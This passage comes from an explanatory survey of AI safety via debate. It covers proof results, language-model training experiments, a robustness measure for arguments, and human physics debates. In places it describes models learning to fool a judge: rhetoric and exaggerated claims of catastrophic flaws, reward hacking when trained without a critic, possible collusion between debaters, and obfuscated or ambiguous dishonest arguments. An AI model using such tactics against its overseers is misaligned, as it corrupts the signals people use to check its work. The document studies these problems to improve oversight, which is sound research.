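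The proof uses a judge who can be convinced of "yes" by at most one of 4d arguments, and the debaters can try two per round. If the judge wrongly rejects the convincing argument the first k times they try it, the debaters have to try every argument more than k times before they can rule out "yes". With d = 10 and k = 100, this takes about 2,000 rounds, during which they can do no better than guess.

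Mistakes at random times can also be harmful. In another example, the judge normally gives the right verdict for three of the four possible pairs of arguments, and cooperating debaters make fewer than nine mistakes on average. If the judge gives the wrong verdict in a random third of rounds, whatever the arguments, the verdict is right with probability 2/3 × 3/4 = 1/2. The verdict then carries no information, and Alice is wrong half the time.

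These are worst-case results for artificial problems, and a language model starts with a lot of information about how people judge arguments. But the results suggest that the accuracy the protocols require of debaters may be hard to reach by learning from fallible judges' verdicts.

### A first attempt with language models

In *When Debate Fails*, Guan and Hou (2026) describe the first end-to-end attempt to train language models with prover–estimator debate. They used QuALITY, a set of multiple-choice questions about passages that are often several thousand words long. Each debate began with the claim that a particular answer was correct. Alice split the claim into subclaims, Bob gave each a probability, and Alice chose one subclaim to continue with. Larger commercial models, GPT-5 mini and Gemini Flash 2.0, stood in for the human judge, and a majority vote over several checks settled each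 leaf.

Both debaters started as copies of Llama-3.2-1B-Instruct, a model with about a billion parameters. Training ran for up to 100 iterations, with three complete debates for each claim in a batch. Guan and Hou updated Bob at every iteration to bring his probabilities closer to the judge models' labels. They updated Alice by reinforcement learning at only every fifth iteration, following the advice to give Bob more updates.

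Neither debater clearly improved. Bob's accuracy stayed at around 0.6, and Alice's average reward was mostly negative. The KL divergence, which measures how far her outputs had moved from the original model's, barely changed. Models with three and eight billion parameters did no better, and the largest took four days to complete 120 iterations.

Guan and Hou conclude that the protocol's incentives and gradient-based training are structurally mismatched, and that the failure is not just a matter of scale. Their evidence doesn't establish this. Alice was updated once every five iterations, so she received at most 20 updates in 100 iterations, and the flat KL divergence shows that she hardly changed. The experiment is therefore weak evidence of where longer training would have led.

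The models also lacked the knowledge the theory assumes. In the debate Guan and Hou reproduce from the three-billion-parameter model, the subclaims had little to do with the claims they were supposed to support. Bob's probabilities were close to 0.5 at every level, even though he could see the passage. If Alice can't produce a relevant split and neither debater can answer the subclaims, the theorem doesn't guarantee an honest Alice any reward. Guan and Hou also note that they used shallow trees and did not test obfuscated arguments. They suggest that future work check that the judge's labels are reliable, train Bob separately until his probabilities are accurate, and only then train the two together.

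### Simpler debates that did train

A much simpler form of debate has produced clearer gains. In *Debate Training Reduces Reward Hacking in RLAIF*, Brown-Cohen and Kenton describe experiments at Google DeepMind that applied reinforcement learning from AI feedback (RLAIF) to competition mathematics. Alice writes a solution, Bob criticises it, and a language model reads the debate and decides whether she is right. The debate has no tree of subclaims. After training, the developers keep only Alice's first response.

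When Alice trained against the judge without Bob, her reward kept rising, but her true accuracy soon peaked and then fell because she was learning to fool the judge. With Bob, her accuracy levelled off above that peak. Debate closed about 45% of the accuracy gap between training with the judge alone and training with the correct answers. If those two methods had reached 60% and 80%, for example, debate would have reached 69%.

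Bob learned to fool the judge too, by writing in bold and capitals and insisting that Alice's solution contained a catastrophic, irrefutable flaw. In preliminary runs with no limit on the length of his visible output, accuracy collapsed. Brown-Cohen and Kenton therefore limited that length, but not the length of his private reasoning. They worry that the limit may also prevent some substantive criticisms. In prover–estimator debate, Bob gives only probabilities, so he cannot use rhetoric, although Alice still chooses the wording of the subclaims.

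Brown-Cohen and Kenton add that debate gives an accurate signal only if both models try as hard as they can to win. Models that are already misaligned could collude to fool the judge. The plan is therefore to start with models that don't yet collude and train them in a way that discourages collusion.

Longer exchanges don't necessarily help. *When does debate help a weak judge?* reports tests on code and logic problems in which most of the benefit came from the critic's first message. Removing the later rebuttals barely changed the judge's performance, though rebuttals might still be useful in training. The post recommends checking that the critic is better than the judge at telling right answers from wrong ones before using debate to label new kinds of data.

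None of these experiments shows whether a trained Bob can cope with a flaw that neither debater can find. In the comments on Brown-Cohen and Irving's post, Irving wrote that studies since the original human experiments had lacked the statistical power to detect the problem. Barnes would like to see whether well-trained, well-informed human judges who engage deeply with each question reach the right answer very reliably. She prefers this test because a study designed to show a small improvement over a baseline needs many examples, so each one has to be cheap and shallow.

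## Whether arguments in real tasks are stable

In prover–estimator debate and fractional-block-sensitivity debate, an honest Alice needs to split claims so that the conclusions still hold despite a few errors. Brown-Cohen and colleagues expect ρ to be a small constant wherever people settle a question by combining many uncertain pieces of evidence, as in empirical science and legal argument. They leave open how often this is true in messy practical debates.

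No one appears to have measured ρ for a sample of real arguments. The values in the table are illustrations calculated from plausible structures for each kind of argument.

| Argument | Assumed structure | ρ, multiplied over the levels | Final claims |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mathematical proof | 30 lemmas of 30 steps, all needed | 900 | 900 |
| Code with separate tests | 20 functions, 120 tests of one function each | 20 | 120 |
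| Code with overlapping tests | 20 functions, 24 tests of five functions each | 4 | 24 |
| Literature review | 66 of 99 papers in favour, and two further conditions | 5.9 | 101 |
| Negligence claim | Four elements, each with five pieces of evidence, of which three are enough | 6.7 | 20 |

The third column is roughly the number of human answers a debate needs, and the fourth is the number people would give if they checked everything.

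### Proofs, code, literature and law

Debate saves nothing on the proof, because every step has to be right. A second correct proof of the same theorem doesn't help. Bob then has to cast doubt on both proofs, since either one would establish the theorem, but he can say that each contains one wrong step in an unknown place, in which case each step still has only a 1/900 chance of being wrong. Barnes and Christiano point out that people have believed some incorrect proofs for years, so such doubts aren't always frivolous.

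For code, Brown-Cohen and colleagues suggest that Alice should supply tests. Bob may doubt any one test, but together they can still make it likely that the program works. Software can run the tests, so the debate is about whether each test is sound, meaning it would have failed if a function it covers were faulty. Suppose a program has 20 functions, each covered by six tests, and the agreed rule is that a function is fine if at least one sound test covers it. To cast doubt on the program, Bob claims that all six tests of some unknown function are unsound.

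If each test covers a single function, each test is unsound with probability 1/20, and ρ is 20. If each test covers five functions, Bob's doubts about all five apply to the same test, so it is unsound with probability 5/20, and ρ is 4. Writing more tests of the same kind doesn't change ρ, which falls only if the tests are broader.

Broader tests are also harder to judge. A person may not be able to tell immediately whether a test would expose a fault in any of five functions. If Alice has to split that claim into five parts that must all hold, the extra level multiplies ρ by five, which brings it back to 20.

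A literature review comes closest to the case that best suits the theory. With 66 of 99 papers in favour, the vote has a ρ of 3.88. With 55 in favour, it would be 9.2. A reviewer also needs to know that the search found the relevant papers and that those papers measured the right outcome. If Alice puts these two conditions in the same split as the papers, each adds 1, for a total ρ of 5.88. If she puts them in a separate split above the vote, that split has a ρ of 3, so the product is 11.6 and the same argument takes about twice as much work to check.

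In a negligence case, the claimant has to establish a duty of care, a breach of it, causation and damage. This conjunction has a ρ of 4. If all five pieces of evidence for each element hold and three would be enough, each element contributes a further 5/3. The defendant only has to defeat one element, so the top split has a ρ of 1 for the defendant. If none of the five pieces of evidence for that element holds, the defendant's total is 1.7.

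Policy judgements often weigh benefits against costs, as in a weighted vote. Suppose a city gives a congestion charge 10 points for lighter traffic, 4 for cleaner air, 4 for faster buses and 2 for revenue, against 12 points of costs. An error about traffic alone would reverse the conclusion, as would errors about both air and buses, so ρ is 2. But people who oppose the charge may reject the weights. The weights are part of the aggregator, and a low ρ is not evidence that they are right.

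### Delicate steps inside a robust vote

The estimate for the literature review assumed that a person could judge each paper directly. Usually a paper has many parts. Suppose 66 of 99 papers support a conclusion, and each paper stands only if 20 steps all hold, such as the choice of sample, the measurements and the statistical analysis. The vote has a ρ of 66/17 and each supporting paper has a ρ of 20, so the product is

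(66/17) × 20 ≈ 78,

compared with 99 × 20 = 1,980 final claims. The whole saving comes from the vote. Debate reduces 99 papers to the equivalent of about four, but each of those still costs 20.

Fractional-block-sensitivity debate would need 356 runs to have a 99% chance of catching a false answer if each level had its own limit on ρ. But the published rules set one limit for all levels, which here would have to be 20. The guaranteed chance of catching a false answer in one run then falls to 1 in 400, and reaching a 99% chance takes 1,840 runs, only slightly fewer than the number of final claims.

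The result also depends on how strict the standard for a paper is. If a paper with 20 sound steps would still meet the standard with only 17 of them sound, its ρ falls from 20 to 5, and the product falls to about 19. If each of the 20 steps instead depends on ten details that must all be correct, the product rises to 776.

Stability at the top of the tree is therefore not enough. Brown-Cohen and colleagues require it at every claim the debate might visit, and Li and colleagues require it at every claim above the leaves. In Li and colleagues' main example, an AI agent carries out a social science research project, and Alice defends one of its modelling assumptions by claiming that two-thirds of the published papers support it. That vote has a ρ of about 4, but Li and colleagues note that such a project involves many separate decisions. If the project stands only when 30 decisions are all defensible,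 and 99 papers bear on each, the product is about 116. If each paper also has 20 necessary steps, the product is about 2,300.

### Physics debates between people

The best-known evidence about real arguments comes from human debates that began at OpenAI in 2019. Barnes and colleagues had people who understood physics well debate in place of capable AI systems, with people who didn't understand it well as judges. One debater honestly defended the correct answer, and the other defended a clearly worse one. They aimed for judges to pick the right answer more than 90% of the time after spending at most ten minutes on the debate.

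Most of the questions came from the book *Thinking Physics*, whose problems are short and need little mathematics but are easy to get wrong. One asks what happens to the water level when a floating ice cube with a large air bubble in it melts. The level stays the same, because floating ice displaces its own weight of water. The researchers wanted to see how debaters combined several lines of reasoning, so they looked for questions without a simple, decisive argument for the right answer. They dropped a question about slinkies because no debater could explain the behavior shown in videos.

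At first the debaters took turns writing messages of up to 350 characters. The researchers planned to show the transcripts to workers on Mechanical Turk, an online labour market, but worried that they would rush. Debates failed even with very capable, motivated judges who spent about an hour and could question the debaters. The dishonest debater dodged questions, pretended to misunderstand them, or steered the discussion away from weak points. In response, the researchers introduced a fixed structure in which each round focused on one disputed claim.

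A dishonest debater could also exploit ambiguity, using "the iceberg" to mean the ice alone in one part of an argument and the ice with its air bubble in another. Cross-examination dealt with this by making debaters commit to a meaning before they knew which part of the argument would be attacked. A human debater can't be copied and questioned as they were earlier in the debate, so the researchers proposed questioning a teammate who had seen only that earlier part.

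By 2020 Barnes and Christiano were also screening judges, accepting only people who answered all five questions on a critical reasoning test correctly but got at least one easy physics question wrong. These changes fixed several weaknesses in the rules, but they did not fix obfuscation. Barnes and Christiano published dishonest argument trees about an iceberg, a circular train track and a ball on a string. At the early branches of each tree, it was unclear which half contained the mistake, and there seemed to be no easy way to find it without checking every claim.

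The honest arguments were also long and delicate. Two honest trees already had about 30 claims each when they were less than half complete. The largest disagreement at any leaf was between probabilities of about 100% and 96%, so judges often had to be at least 99% confident to favour the honest side, which Barnes and Christiano thought was probably unreasonable. This matches the theory's prediction for conjunctions. If 25 leaves must all hold, a debater can reject the conclusion completely by doubting each leaf by only 4%.

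Barnes and Christiano concluded that debate could verify some arguments too large for an unaided person, but that these arguments might still have to be small compared with the computation used in training. They believed that many important decisions had no argument small or robust enough. They thought further progress was more likely to come from machine-learning experiments or theory than from more debates between people.

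The experiments are weaker evidence than this conclusion might suggest. In an interview with Filan (2021), Barnes said that the team had not robustly shown by experiment that debaters can obfuscate. They had written some obfuscated arguments, looked them over and judged that a practised debater could generally produce them. She also told a reader of the 2020 post that the team had not systematically tested whether other experts could find the flaws. An expert in mechanics might have found some of the arguments suspicious, for example because calculating with energy is usually simpler than calculating with forces. But that suspicion comes from experience with many problems, and it is hard to justify to a judge who lacks that experience.

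Later experiments mostly test whether debate makes judges more accurate. *Empirical Progress on Debate*, a talk published by FAR.AI, describes experiments with people, for which researchers hired half of New York University's debate team. The debaters argued about a story the judge had not read, and they could support their claims with verified quotations. The researchers compared this with "consultancy", in which a single adviser argues for an answer that has an even chance of being wrong. Brown-Cohen and colleagues see some positive signs in later work on debate, most of which used language models as both debaters and judges.

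Better accuracy on such tasks doesn't show whether stable arguments are common. A debater who knows the story can often refute a false claim with one quotation, so the debate rarely depends on a long chain of reasoning. An experiment on stability would have to record the structure of the honest arguments as well as the verdicts.

### Whether fuzzy arguments should be delicate

Brown-Cohen and colleagues argue that the stability requirement is natural for human judgement, because people should distrust a conclusion that depends on combining many imprecise subclaims exactly. Li and colleagues make the same case. If people misjudge each of 20 steps 5% of the time, independently, they will judge all 20 correctly only 36% of the time. The same error rate would almost never overturn a vote in which 66 of 99 papers agree. On this view, a debate loses little by rejecting a delicate argument, because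 nobody had good grounds to accept it.

The requirement also applies only to the argument Alice chooses. If she knows ten delicate arguments and one stable argument for a true claim, training should teach her to use the stable one.

This defence works best when nobody understands the steps better than the people judging them. In the physics debates, the debaters understood the questions and the judges didn't. Barnes and Christiano argue that experts are often justified in being 90% confident of an answer even when they couldn't, in a reasonable time, write an argument that supports the same confidence and that a layperson could check step by step. An expert who recognises a familiar kind of problem makes one reliable judgement, but to convince a layperson, the expert may have to replace it with dozens of steps that all have to hold. The argument is then delicate because a layperson is judging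 it, even though the expert's own evidence is strong.

### Conjunctions and translation

Barnes's objection that stability excludes conjunctive arguments no longer holds under the corrected definition, but conjunctions are still a problem for efficiency, because debating one takes as much work as checking every part. That is manageable for a physics argument with a few dozen leaves, but for the contract with 44,850 pairs of clauses, it eliminates the savings debate was meant to provide.

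Barnes thought that independent lines of evidence might have helped the honest debaters in her experiments. Such lines can lower ρ if each one is short. Two separate 60-step proofs of the same answer still have a ρ of 60, for the same reason that a second proof of a theorem doesn't help. But suppose Alice has nine lines of evidence, each with five necessary steps, and any five of the lines are enough to settle the question. If all nine hold, the vote has a ρ of 9/5 and each line has a ρ of 5, so the whole argument has a ρ of 9/5 × 5 = 9.

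Barnes doubts that debaters always have a compact and stable argument for what they know. She cites Christiano's example of unsupervised translation, in which a model learns to translate by reading a lot of text in each of two languages, without ever seeing a sentence paired with its translation. Suppose the judge speaks only English, and Alice claims that a foreign word means "river" rather than "road". Her evidence might be that 6,000 of the 10,000 passages containing the word make better sense with "river". A majority vote over those passages has a ρ of 6, which is quite stable.

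The problem starts one level down, where the judge can tell whether an English passage makes sense only if the other words in it are translated correctly. If ten other words have to be right, each passage has a ρ of 10, and the product is 60. Each of those words depends on thousands more passages, so the product is 3,600 after another two levels and 216,000 after two more. Some of the later passages will contain the original word, so the argument may also become circular. The argument has plenty of redundancy, but it doesn't reach a claim that this judge can settle alone, and redefining stability can't fix that.

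Barnes described to Filan a related difficulty with rules of thumb that a model has learned from its training data. One way for Alice to defend such a rule in a debate would be to state how well it worked on each half of the training data, and then on each half of whichever half was disputed. But an efficient model would not have stored these figures, so she couldn't support her own subclaims.

Sampling would help in some cases. If developers still have the training data and the right answers, they can draw 1,000 examples at random and let Alice apply the rule to each. Suppose the agreed standard is at least 800 successes, and the rule works on 900. The split then has a ρ of 900/101, or about 8.9, and Alice doesn't have to remember anything. This tests how well the rule worked in training, but someone still has to judge whether the new case is similar enough for the rule to apply. Sampling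 also requires known answers, which unsupervised translation doesn't have.

### Evidence with a shared flaw

Votes lower ρ only if the items in them are real evidence for the conclusion. *Correlated evidence can quietly break debate's stability construction*, the unreviewed forum note about shared blind spots, was written about the 2025 majority-vote theorem, but its warning applies to any vote whose pieces of evidence are connected in a hidden way.

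Suppose 21 pieces of evidence all rely on one assumption that is false 5% of the time, so they all fail together. Checking the pieces one at a time won't reveal the connection, because independent pieces could have the same error rate. Alice also chooses the evidence, so the judge doesn't know which assumption to investigate.

The note treats this shared assumption as the worst case, but another kind of connection between the pieces makes the vote fail more often. Suppose that 10% of the time, something makes a random 11 of the 21 pieces wrong. Each piece is still wrong only about 5% of the time, but the vote fails 10% of the time. No pattern of errors can make a unanimous vote fail more than about twice as often as its pieces. The ρ of such a vote already allows for this, so the attack does not affect the corrected theorem.

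The aggregator may still be unreliable when subclaims share a flaw. Suppose 66 papers support a treatment, and all of them use the same faulty questionnaire. If a person can see the fault by examining any one of the papers, the shared fault helps to expose a false conclusion, because all 66 subclaims are false and Alice loses whichever supporting paper Bob picks. If nobody can see the fault from a single paper, people will judge every paper to be sound, and Alice will win with a false conclusion. In that case, either the rule that most papers must hold up was wrong, or people misjudged the papers. The protocols assume that neither happens.

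The protocol could require Alice to add a subclaim that the papers have no serious flaw in common. In the vote with 66 of 99 papers, this raises ρ only from 3.88 to 4.88, and Bob would pick the new subclaim about one time in five. However, the subclaim may be hard to judge. Brown-Cohen and Irving ask whether a person given three pieces of evidence for a claim can accurately say whether they are independent. Ruling out a common serious flaw is easier than establishing complete independence, but someone still has to look across the whole literature.

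As a partial defence, the note proposes estimating from many past debates how often a prover's pieces of evidence fail together, and rejecting votes where that risk is too high. Under the corrected rules, developers could use records of past debates to decide which aggregators to allow. According to the note, however, a patient adversary could first build up a clean record.

### Machine-checked proofs and proof advice

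Brown-Cohen and colleagues hope that the relevant problems either depend precisely on every subclaim, as mathematical proofs do, or rest on noisy evidence, as scientific findings do. Debaters could then write the exact parts in Lean, where software checks each step, and use prover–estimator debate for the rest.

In the mixed case with 99 papers, suppose 14 of the 20 steps in each paper are exact, such as algebra or statistical computation, and a machine can check all of them. A human still has to judge the other six steps and one new subclaim, that the formal statements mean what the paper's words mean. The ρ for each paper then falls from 20 to 7, and the product falls from 78 to about 27. But Alice has to write out the exact parts in full, as she would in doubly-efficient debate.

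The new subclaim could be hard to settle. A proof checker can confirm that a calculation follows from its assumptions, but not that "displacement" in a formula has the meaning the argument depends on. The physics debates also don't clearly belong to either class, because their arguments had long chains of necessary steps, like proofs, but used ordinary words whose meaning debaters could shift. A Lean proof of the mechanics would help only after the two sides had agreed on a formal description of the iceberg, and much of the original dispute was about how to describe it.

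In the comments on Brown-Cohen and Irving's post, Pfau proposed a way to find out how often stable arguments exist, using "proof advice" questions about whether a particular textbook uses theorem Y to prove theorem X. The debaters can see the textbook's proof, but the judge can't. A dishonest debater may present a different proof that is also correct, so the judge can't settle the question by checking the mathematics, and the debaters have to argue about which proof would be more natural or clearer. Pfau meant these questions as stand-ins for research advice in general.

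This would be a useful test because every question has a known answer, while the arguments about it are matters of judgement. Suppose Alice lists five considerations, such as whether Y appears earlier in the book and whether Y's assumptions fit X, and the majority decides. If four of the five favour the right answer, ρ is 2. Researchers could calculate ρ for many questions and report how often an honest debater finds a tree below a given cost.

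They could also measure how often the aggregator fails, which is usually impossible when nobody knows the right answer. A textbook author may choose an unusual proof even though most considerations point to the standard one. In that case, the vote would be wrong even if every subclaim were answered correctly. Pfau wrote that it is unclear what independent evidence would look like in this domain. All five considerations might reflect a single judgement about what is natural, and a low ρ would then make the argument look better supported than it is.
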